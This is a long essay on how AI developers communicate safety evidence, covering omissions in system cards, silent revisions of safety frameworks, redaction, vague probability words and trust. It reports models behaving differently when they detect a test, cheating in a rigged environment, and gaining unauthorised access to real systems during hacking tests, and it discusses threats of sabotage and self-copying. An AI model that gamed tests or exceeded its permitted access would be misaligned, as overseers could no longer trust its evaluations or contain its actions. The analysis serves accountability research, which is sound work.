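The hospital in the earlier example gains 1 unit from each success, loses 30 from each failure and can accept a failure rate of up to about 3.2%. Suppose a developer reports a failure rate of 2%, which is correct on average, but leaves out that the rate is 1% for patients under 75 and 6% for the fifth of patients who are 75 or older. The hospital uses the system for everyone and gains 0.38 per case. If it had known about the difference, it would have used the system only for the younger patients and gained 0.55 per case, averaged over all patients, so it loses about 170 units over 1,000 cases because of the omission. If the developer instead leaves out that the rate is 1.8% on weekdays and 2.5% at weekends, the hospital loses nothing, because it would use the system all week anyway.

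A clinician decides whether to act on a prediction about one patient. That decision could change if the clinician learns that the system's test left out failed extubations or that the system doesn't measure coughing, but not if they learn how many layers the network has.

The patient, or a relative, decides whether to accept the plan or ask for a delay. They need to know how often the tube has to go back in, what another day on the ventilator would risk, and whether a doctor checks the prediction first. People given the same answers will make different decisions. Someone who has already had a tube put back in an emergency may prefer to wait at odds another patient would accept.

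The regulator needs the most information because it decides for every hospital at once and can attach conditions. It could use error rates for different groups of patients to approve the system for only some of them, and a list of the hospitals in the test data to decide whether to require a trial elsewhere first. It would also want to know about any test the developer started and abandoned, which would be of little use to a patient.

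Omissions can be harmless one at a time and harmful together. If a developer reports 2% and leaves out three problems that each add half a percentage point, none of them alone takes the rate past 3.2%, but all three take it to 3.5%. The developer therefore has to apply the test to all the omissions together. It also has to guess what would change the listener's mind, and has a commercial reason to guess that bad news wouldn't. It can ask a single hospital, but it has to write a public document for the most demanding reasonable reader, which makes the document longer.

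Another objection is that people may be entitled to know some things regardless of what they would do about them. I think this holds for patients in particular.

A patient might want to know that an AI system contributed to the decision even if knowing wouldn't have changed their agreement to the plan. The decision test sets a minimum for disclosure, and consent can require more.

People who work with test results already sort information in roughly this way. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about what a report on an AI test should contain. The interviewees treated some items as useful extras and others as essential to their work.

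The essential details also depend on the claim. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations lists the evidence to report for each of three kinds of claim. It emphasizes the harness, the software that runs a model during a test. A harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes with a simpler harness. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know which harness the testers used, because failure with the simpler one is much weaker evidence of safety.

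### The Mythos 5.2 system card

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a system card that included an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Within days, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the card lacked a result readers needed.

The dispute is about evaluation awareness. In the audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the investigator had used the tools to link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. According to cheema, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema credits Anthropic with seriously trying to measure this awareness and with admitting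 that it lowers confidence in the results. But cheema finds the wording about how common it is confusing, and says Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour.

A figure of 43% is compatible with very different conclusions. In an audit of 1,000 transcripts, for example, 10 might contain harmful behaviour, and awareness of the test might have shaped a choice in 430. If the awareness only made the model's work tidier, real use would also produce about 10 harmful cases per 1,000. If it stopped the model from causing harm in 43 of the 430, real use would produce 53. If the model misbehaved in the original 10 only because it treated the scenario as a game, real use would produce none. A company deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would want to know which of these is true, so the omission matters under the decision test.

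Readers can't safely guess what isn't disclosed, because recent measurements point in opposite directions. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the decisions of six models in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong.

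An outside experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with tighter safeguards, suggests the reverse problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in an environment that tempts it to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

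In Anthropic's defence, the effect of awareness is harder to measure than its frequency, because someone has to establish what the model would have done without it. But the company had a way to try, since its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has a five-page section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. A better defence is that cheema could ask the question only because Anthropic had published the 43% figure. If critics are harder on developers who report half of a result than on those who report nothing, developers will learn to measure less.

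In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found a similar gap in the card's account of biological risk. Graders estimated that reproducing the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. Without that score, a reader can see that the risk has grown but not how close it is to the point where Anthropic would act.

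A simple comparison can leave out information the listener needs. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests. Hospital staff who hear only the comparison don't know whether any of the tests involved medicine.

### Long reports and short summaries

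The June system card is more than 300 pages long and would take over ten hours to read at two minutes a page. A hospital manager who reads 20 pages at random has about a one in fifteen chance of seeing a caveat that appears only once. If the manager misses it, the effect is much the same as if Anthropic had left it out, although the company can truthfully say that the card included it.

A long report can also lack what a specialist needs. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal test software, proprietary methods or large computing budgets, so outsiders can't easily repeat them. It adds that this is common in the industry, and that the card discloses more about model comparisons and contamination (test material appearing in a model's training data) than the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed.

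Cutting the card to 20 pages would help the manager but hurt the researchers who check its methods. The usual remedy is layered disclosure: a short summary for people who will read nothing else, a full report for specialists, and the underlying data for anyone who wants to redo the analysis. But the caveats may then appear only in the full report or the data, which the people who most need them never read.

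A summary can keep its caveats. The two-page summary of the June card states that Anthropic's judgment about novel biological weapons is "much less clear" than for earlier models. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company has raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, and explains why. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states near the top that in one set of tests the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

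Information may be lost later, when a customer condenses the summary into a slide and then reduces the slide to the words "low risk". A developer can't prevent that, but it can apply the decision test to each layer as though it were the only one.

Layers written at different times can also be inconsistent. METR's (2026) summary of its tests in the Mythos 5.2 card records its observations as of 23 September. METR later used far more internal information to complete a fuller assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it now refers readers to that assessment. Which version people read could affect their conclusions. Mowshowitz cites the fuller assessment's estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 times when he disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research.

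### Counting what is missing

Evaluation Cards are meant to reveal omissions automatically. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on good evaluation practice and listed what a report should contain. Their software searched public sources covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and about 102,000 results. It gives each benchmark a completeness score, the share of 28 fields that the public record fills, with partial credit for partial entries. The fields include the test's purpose, scoring method and known limits.

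The median benchmark scored 10.7%, or about three fields out of 28. This score probably understates how much documentation exists. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation record in the database, so the median benchmark very likely had no record, and its documentation may be in a paper that the software had not processed. The score is better evidence that little documentation is available in one place than that little has been written.

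Other findings are harder to explain away. For 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness was allowed in the model's answers. For 180 pairings of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers filled in none of these settings and the outsiders filled in 16.6%. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of all pairings of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, although this threshold doesn't allow for chance variation.

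Reuel and colleagues warn that the completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor". A developer could fill in all 28 fields for a test of twenty harmless questions and score 100%, while a demanding but poorly documented test would score badly. If customers reward high scores, developers will have a reason to improve the paperwork before the tests. The researchers therefore assign no grades, pass marks or rankings, and show readers which fields are empty.

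Their cards also use layered disclosure. The default view, for regulators and other non-specialists, has three fixed entries in plain language: what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Specialists can switch to a detailed view of the same record. A fixed place for a caveat makes it harder to omit, but one "main" caveat can't serve every reader. For the extubation system, a clinician might most need to know about coughing, while a regulator might most need to know about untested groups. Interviewees liked the cards, but the researchers have not yet systematically tested whether people use them well.

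### Changes that developers do not announce

A document that was complete when published can mislead people later if the developer changes it without telling them. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests they will run and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every version he could retrieve from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions.

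Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the pairs came with such an account, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes.

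| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment or type of commitment, and the direction of change | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or type of commitment, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

By a strict standard, 64% of the changes were silent, and by a lenient one, 30%. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model accelerates research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

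The study has a serious weakness, which Zhu acknowledges. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and the checks came from other runs and models, not from a second person coding independently. On a sample, two further models agreed with Zhu about 94% of the time on whether an account pointed to a change at all, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate full from partial announcements. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. Neither figure is a count of harmful omissions, because not every material change would alter a reader's decision. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write these accounts may simply be more eager to describe what they have added.

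Longer accounts of revisions did not clearly help, but redlines, which show every edit, did. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard. xAI published no account of its four revisions. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

A list of changes can still leave out important information. In June, Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that limited its help with building frontier AI models. A forum comment quotes the first version of the *System Card* as stating that such safeguards "will not be visible to the user". A researcher getting worse answers would have had no reason to switch to another model. Two days later, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that an older model takes over and users of its apps are notified. It listed the edits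 to the *System Card* in a changelog, which names the sections that changed but doesn't mention that the earlier safeguard had been invisible.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires different disclosures to different audiences. A hospital system that predicts whether patients are ready for extubation would probably count as high-risk. Its manufacturer would have to give the hospital instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. These requirements come close to the decision test and would cover the 6% failure rate among older patients. Regulators can see much more detailed technical documentation.

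The patient gets less information. The Act requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, but this duty covers only listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and bedside predictions of this kind aren't listed. Whether the patient hears about the system depends on the hospital and on national medical law.

Developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, and explain their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build products on them. They must publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

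The general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, gives more detailed rules for those models. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's risks. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive material. According to Zhu, they must also review the framework at least once a year and send the AI Office any update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a justification for material changes. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a list of every changed commitment, so a line such as "we made our procedures more flexible" might satisfy both. The AI Office receives successive versions and could compare them, but a customer with only a summary can't.

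### Redaction

Some facts that would help an honest reader would also help an attacker or a competitor. A precise account of how testers got past a model's protections against weapons requests could let someone else do the same. Most customers only need to know that testers succeeded, how much effort it took and whether the developer has fixed the problem, and the developer can usually publish that much without revealing the method. A regulator or auditor who has to judge the fix can see the rest in confidence.

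Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a fact that bears on safety. Disclosing a secret mainly harms the company, while hiding a danger harms other people. A developer may reasonably keep its training recipe from rivals. But if the recipe includes data from only one hospital, other hospitals need to know that, and the developer can tell them without revealing the rest.

A developer that redacts a report can mark each redaction, describe what kind of information it removed and why, and name who has seen the full text. It should also state whether the missing material would weaken the conclusion. For example, it could write, "We have removed the name of the company that supplied our test data. The regulator has seen it, and the error rates are unaffected." Grice calls this opting out. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a section on the scope of its redactions.

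Outside reviewers can also disclose how much control the developer had over what they published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states near the top that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. The reviewers report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions. METR's summary for the Mythos 5.2 card includes a similar note that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text before METR approved it.

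Such statements are useful, but a veto limits what readers can infer from them. If a company blocked an entire review, the statement disclosing the veto would go unpublished too, and the public would see only the reviews the company had allowed. Reviewers could reduce this problem by announcing each review when they begin it, so outsiders would notice if one never appeared.

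## Clarity: words, numbers and ranges

Readers can misunderstand a safety report even when it is complete. Under Grice's maxim of manner, speakers should avoid ambiguity, but safety reports often include verbal probabilities, which are very ambiguous words such as "unlikely" used in place of numbers. The problem is easy to overlook because the writer and reader both think they know what the word means.

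### Sherman Kent's table

In 1951 a group of American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

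In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed that analysts give each term a fixed meaning.

| Kent's term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87% to 99% |
| Probable | 63% to 87% |
| Chances about even | 40% to 60% |
| Probably not | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2% to 12% |

This table has no word for a 15% chance, which is too high for "almost certainly not" and too low for "probably not". Extubation fails in 10% to 20% of patients who seem ready, so the table has no word for most of that range.

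Later scales match words to numbers in incompatible ways. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) calls anything below 33% "unlikely" and anything below 10% "very unlikely". A review board at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga advises researchers to call a side effect "frequent" if it affects between 10% and 50% of volunteers. A doctor following published guidance could therefore describe a 15% risk of a side effect as either "unlikely" or "frequent".

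The intelligence agencies liked Kent's idea but did not adopt it. He called colleagues who preferred words "poets" and those who preferred odds "mathematicians". The poets had a motive besides taste, since a writer who predicts "a serious possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens.

### How readers interpret the climate panel's words

David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the IPCC's scale in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They showed 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The answers were too close to 50%. Readers took "very likely", which the panel uses for probabilities above 90%, to mean something lower, and "very unlikely", which it uses for probabilities below 10%, to mean something higher. Their answers also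 varied, partly with their politics and their views on climate change.

Some volunteers saw the range printed in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". Whatever their views on the climate, their answers were closer to what the panel meant, and they distinguished the terms more sharply. Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages for a 2014 paper and found the same pattern. Readers who could look up the panel's conversion table still misread the words, so a glossary at the front of a report is a weak substitute for putting the range beside the word.

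Part of the drift towards 50% may be noise, because a reader who misjudges a phrase that means "below 10%" has far more room to guess too high than too low. Whatever the cause, readers of a safety report would overestimate the danger when they saw "harm is very unlikely" and underestimate the protection when they saw "we are very likely to catch it". Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with claims about AI, though those claims use the same words.

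### Graded claims in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argues that the risk from misaligned models is low in eight numbered claims, seven of which contain a graded word. Claim 1 is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely". The term means a dangerous flaw that nobody has noticed, although it affects the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations. Claim 3 has four sub-claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

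Mowshowitz goes through the report's definitions term by term and is grateful for them. They cover "misalignment", "pervasive", "severe", "known" and several other terms, but none of the terms he lists expresses probability. He says that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have no strict definitions either, so the overall conclusion is bound to be "kind of vibey".

Anthropic is more explicit about how the claims fit together. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the structure. The report treats risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards don't prevent. Most of the argument concerns misalignment that arises by itself and does damage in one of eight ways, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic divides this misalignment into three types.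 For each type, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists by the expected harm if it does, and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The post gives the following levels.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, in many situations | Very low | Not stated | Somewhat low |
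| Unknown, severe, in particular situations | Low (probability and harm together) | See left | Low |

This structure is sensible, but nobody can multiply "very low" by "somewhat low". If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, multiplying two "lows" gives anything from 0.01% to 1%, and multiplying three gives anything from 0.0001% to 0.1%. Each word may seem clear on its own, but the range of possible values widens with each multiplication.

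It may also look odd that two "unlikely" sub-claims and two "somewhat unlikely" ones add up to "very unlikely". This can be legitimate. Let "unlikely" mean 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and "somewhat unlikely" mean 35%, or odds of 7 to 13. If a reader starts undecided and the four sub-claims rest on separate evidence, the odds multiply:

1/4 × 1/4 × 7/13 × 7/13 ≈ 0.018

That is a probability of about 1.8%, comfortably "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale.

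However, the evidence is not separate. Much of it consists of not having seen the models misbehave, which is reassuring only if they couldn't have hidden it, and that is Claim 1. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 1 is itself graded only "unlikely", so let the chance that it is false also be 20%, and let the evidence be worthless in that case, which puts the reader back at 50%. The probability is then

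0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 11%

or about six times higher. The percentages are invented, and a reader who starts out more optimistic will get a smaller answer. But Anthropic's words are compatible with both calculations, and a reader can't tell which is closer to what the company believes.

Mowshowitz points out that two of Anthropic's risk ratings seem to conflict, even without numbers. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk includes this one, so it can't be lower than "low", yet Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support an overall rating of "very low". Perhaps the company uses "low" more loosely in Claim 8 than in the overall rating, and defining the terms would show whether it does.

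### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic reported a growing risk months before it changed its main label from "very low" to "low". In February it rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and in April it rated Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body, until Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. In August the rating became "low", but someone who had read only the uncorrected June summary would have seen no change. A number beside each word would have made the June mistake harder to overlook.

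The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for the August change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, all in tests of hacking ability. The testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models online, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was discovered in August, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

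Another reason for the new wording was the British government's evaluation, in which models attacked real targets, although Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published the report, according to the LessWrong post. Anthropic chose "low" out of caution, so the change in wording reflects less confidence in the argument at least as much as a change in the models.

A lay reader would have trouble learning this from the news. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) suggests that the danger itself has grown. The article explains that the risks are still low but not as low as before, which matches the labels. But the fourth incident dates from January, so some of what worried Anthropic in the summer was already true when the risk was rated "very low" in February.

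SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) made a larger error by reporting that Anthropic had raised the "chance" of such events from "very low" to "low" and placing them among "smaller hazards". Anthropic's rating covers harm as well as chance, and this threat is one of three that the company treats as potentially catastrophic. A technology journalist with the report at hand misread the rating, so a parent or a nurse who sees only the word is unlikely to read it correctly. Specialists had little more information, since Jurkovic and colleagues based their review for METR solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

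### Whether there is an honest number to give

Researchers can measure the extubation system's accuracy by counting how often it is right, but they can't use this method to find the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened. If Anthropic had written "0.4%", readers would have assumed that the figure came from a measurement, which would have misled them in a different way. On automated research, another of the three threats, the company wrote that it did "not have consensus on a specific likelihood", which is a respectable reason for not giving a single figure.

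Disagreement about a likelihood is a poor reason to print no figures. People who disagree can report the range of their estimates, for example by writing that staff estimates ran from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. Anyone who chooses "low" over "medium" must also have at least a rough idea of where one stops and the other begins. Mowshowitz is inclined to say "medium". Without figures, neither he, Anthropic nor their readers can tell whether the two disagree by a factor of ten or use different words for the same probability.

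A single estimate of the probability of catastrophe is impossible to check, so a false one would do harm and never be discovered. A year without a catastrophe fits an estimate of 1% about as well as an estimate of 5%. But a company can show whether it is calibrated by giving probabilities for smaller questions that get answered. When Anthropic announced the first three incidents in July, for example, it could have stated the probability that its search had missed another. The answer arrived within weeks. A few dozen forecasts like that would give outsiders some basis for judging how the company uses the word "unlikely".

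### Computing confidence in a safety case

Some safety engineers hope to calculate the number for a whole safety case from its parts. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, do so with subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, then

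belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The three always sum to 1. With no observations, everything is uncertainty, and the uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate.

In a simple argument about the extubation system, the next patient is safe only if the prediction is right and a clinician examines the patient before acting on it. The hospital has checked 98 predictions, and 90 were right. It has watched clinicians only eight times, and they examined the patient every time.

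| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction is right | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| A clinician examines the patient | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The last row comes from the method's version of "and", which assumes that the two bodies of evidence don't overlap. The method turns each of the first two rows into a single probability by adding half of the uncertainty to the belief. This gives 0.91 and 0.90, and multiplying them gives 0.82 as the probability that both hold.

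The three-part answer is more useful than the 0.82 because it shows where the doubt comes from. Most of the 0.13 uncertainty is there because the hospital has watched its clinicians only eight times. If it watched them 98 times and they examined the patient every time, the uncertainty would fall to 0.03.

The weak point is the step from evidence to conclusion. Herd and colleagues require two more opinions for each step: how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true, and how far if it is false. Say that the counts come from London and the conclusion is about Tokyo. An engineer who chooses 0.9 and 0.2 gets

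0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77

A colleague who chooses 0.7 instead of 0.9 gets 0.61 instead of 0.77, and neither engineer has counts to support the choice. The calculation is still useful because it makes both engineers state a judgment that would otherwise stay hidden, but a regulator who sees only "0.77" will not know that it depends on a judgment.

Decimals make this worse. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply the same formulas to a program that detects traffic cones. It found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then rightly added more uncertainty by hand, because the formula accounts only for the number of observations and they did not know enough about the quality of the data. Even if sampling error were the only problem,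 the count would support no more than "96%, give or take one point", so the last two digits of 0.9558 are false precision.

The "belief" of 0.96 is also easy to misread. It is very nearly the share of cones that the program found, whereas the safety case needs to establish whether the program is good enough. The test is overwhelming evidence that the program would meet a requirement to find 90% of cones and would fail a requirement to find 99%, and a belief of 0.96 describes neither of those results.

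Calculating confidence also takes a lot of work. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who reviewed methods for doing so for NASA, complained that the published papers "present no empirical evidence of scalability". Diemert and Weber (2026) try to supply this evidence in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. They estimate the work needed for an argument of about 350 parts, roughly the average size of six published cases.

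| Method | Typical decisions | Worst-case decisions | Typical hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 971 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | 735 | 1,716 | 26 |

Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus, lets engineers grade their beliefs in words. The other two methods use numbers from probability theory and a generalisation of it.

Diemert and Weber estimated about two days' work, which would be trivial for a hospital system or a frontier model, but they did not time anybody. They assumed that judging a piece of evidence takes five minutes on average and that each decision about a step in the argument takes thirty seconds. With the Bayesian method, judging 132 pieces of evidence takes about 11 of the 14 hours. If each piece took an hour, which is little time for a long test report, the total would be about 135 hours. Engineers have to read the evidence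 anyway, so the calculation would not add all of that time.

Graydon and Holloway had a more basic objection, which estimates of working time don't address. They found little reason to trust the methods' results and constructed cases in which the results were implausible. To meet this objection, someone would have to show that systems with a computed confidence of 0.95 are safe more often than systems with 0.80. Until then, the calculation is better used inside the engineering team, to find the weakest part of an argument, than as a figure for the public.

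### Counting patients

People who will never read a safety case can still use numbers expressed as counts of people. Suppose a version of the extubation system warns when a patient is not ready. The developer calls it "90% accurate", meaning that it gives the right answer for 90% of patients who are not ready and 90% of those who are. Most people would conclude that a warning is 90% likely to be correct.

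Now take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are not ready.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not ready | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ready | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 warnings are false, even though the system is as accurate as the developer claimed. There are nine times as many ready patients as unready ones, so wrongly flagging a small share of the ready patients produces as many warnings as correctly flagging a large share of the unready ones. A clinician who sees a warning should check the patient again rather than assume the system is right.

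The relative can also use the count to answer their question. Of the 820 patients who get no warning, 10 are not ready, or about one in 80. The relative can understand this without knowing what a false positive is. The ward manager can see that, for every 1,000 patients, nurses will have to deal with 180 warnings and the system will miss 10 unready patients, whom somebody else would have to notice.

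A count has to come with a description of the patients. In a hospital with sicker patients, 300 in 1,000 might not be ready. The same system would then give 340 warnings, of which 270 would be correct, and it would miss 30 unready patients. The chance that a warning is right would rise from 50% to 79%, even though the developer's "90%" would stay the same.

Round counts can also suggest more certainty than there is. If the test included only 100 patients who were not ready, and the system missed ten of them, the long-run miss rate could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 18 in every 100. A report that gives the count should also give this range.

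### Word, number, range and evidence

Developers communicate uncertainty best by giving a word, a number, a range and a description of the evidence together. For the extubation system, this takes three sentences: "The system usually catches patients who are not ready. In our test it caught 90 out of 100, and the long-run figure is probably between 82 and 95. We tested it on past records from one London hospital, so we know less about how it would do in yours." A listener who remembers only "usually" still understands the main point, and the number stops "usually" from meaning 60% to one person and 99% to another. The range covers only chance variation in which patients were in the test, so the last sentence is needed to explain that results may differ at another hospital.

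The US National Intelligence Council has tried something similar, pairing a probability word with "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence according to the quality of the sources. In a safety report this could produce the sentence "we have low confidence that the risk is low", which few readers would get right the first time. A plain account of what the testers did is longer but harder to misread. (Whether admitting so much makes people trust the speaker less is a separate question.)

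The same form would also work for judgments that are not based on counts. Anthropic's August rating, for example, might have read (with invented figures): "Low, meaning less than a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe over the next year. Our staff's estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, and most were below 1 in 100. They are based mainly on the fact that we have not seen the models hide misbehaviour, and we have not yet read the transcripts of the British tests." A statement like that would make Anthropic easier to criticise, and Mowshowitz could say whether his "medium" means a higher probability.

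## Trust and reliance after uncertainty is admitted

Experiments on official statistics suggest that publishing a range reduces trust only slightly. This is relevant to AI developers, who may worry that customers will trust them less if they publish a range and describe the gaps in their evidence. Unfortunately, the experiments also suggest that people often ignore how large the uncertainty is.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

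Trust in a claim, the belief that it is right, can differ from trust in its source, the belief that the people behind it are honest and competent. A nurse may think that a developer reported its test fairly but still doubt the result because only 231 patients took part. Admitting uncertainty should lower listeners' trust in a figure they had assumed was exact, but it gives them no obvious reason to trust the source less.

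Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the communicator, from trusting, which the receiver does. A system or speaker can be trustworthy even if nobody recognises it.

Reliance is behaviour, so a clinician relies on the extubation system when they act on its prediction, whatever they feel about it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI terrible at maths but used it anyway because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

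*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. It defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Counting how often people follow a system's advice can't show whether they are over-relying or under-relying.

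Suppose the extubation system is right in 86 of 100 cases. A clinician who follows every prediction makes 86 correct decisions. A second clinician overrules the system 15 times, and in ten of those cases the system was wrong. This clinician makes 91 correct decisions, 81 by following correct predictions and ten by rejecting wrong ones. The second clinician is better for the patients, despite relying on the system less and perhaps scoring lower on a trust questionnaire.

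Communication about safety should aim for trust that matches how safe the system is. A developer could raise trust in a dangerous medical product with a friendlier voice or a better logo, and patients would be worse off. When an experiment shows that admitting uncertainty lowers trust, the drop is not necessarily a harm, because the admission helps people who trusted the system too much.

### Official statistics with and without a range

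Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in the UK. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated how much they trusted the number and the writers of the report it came from, on scales from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

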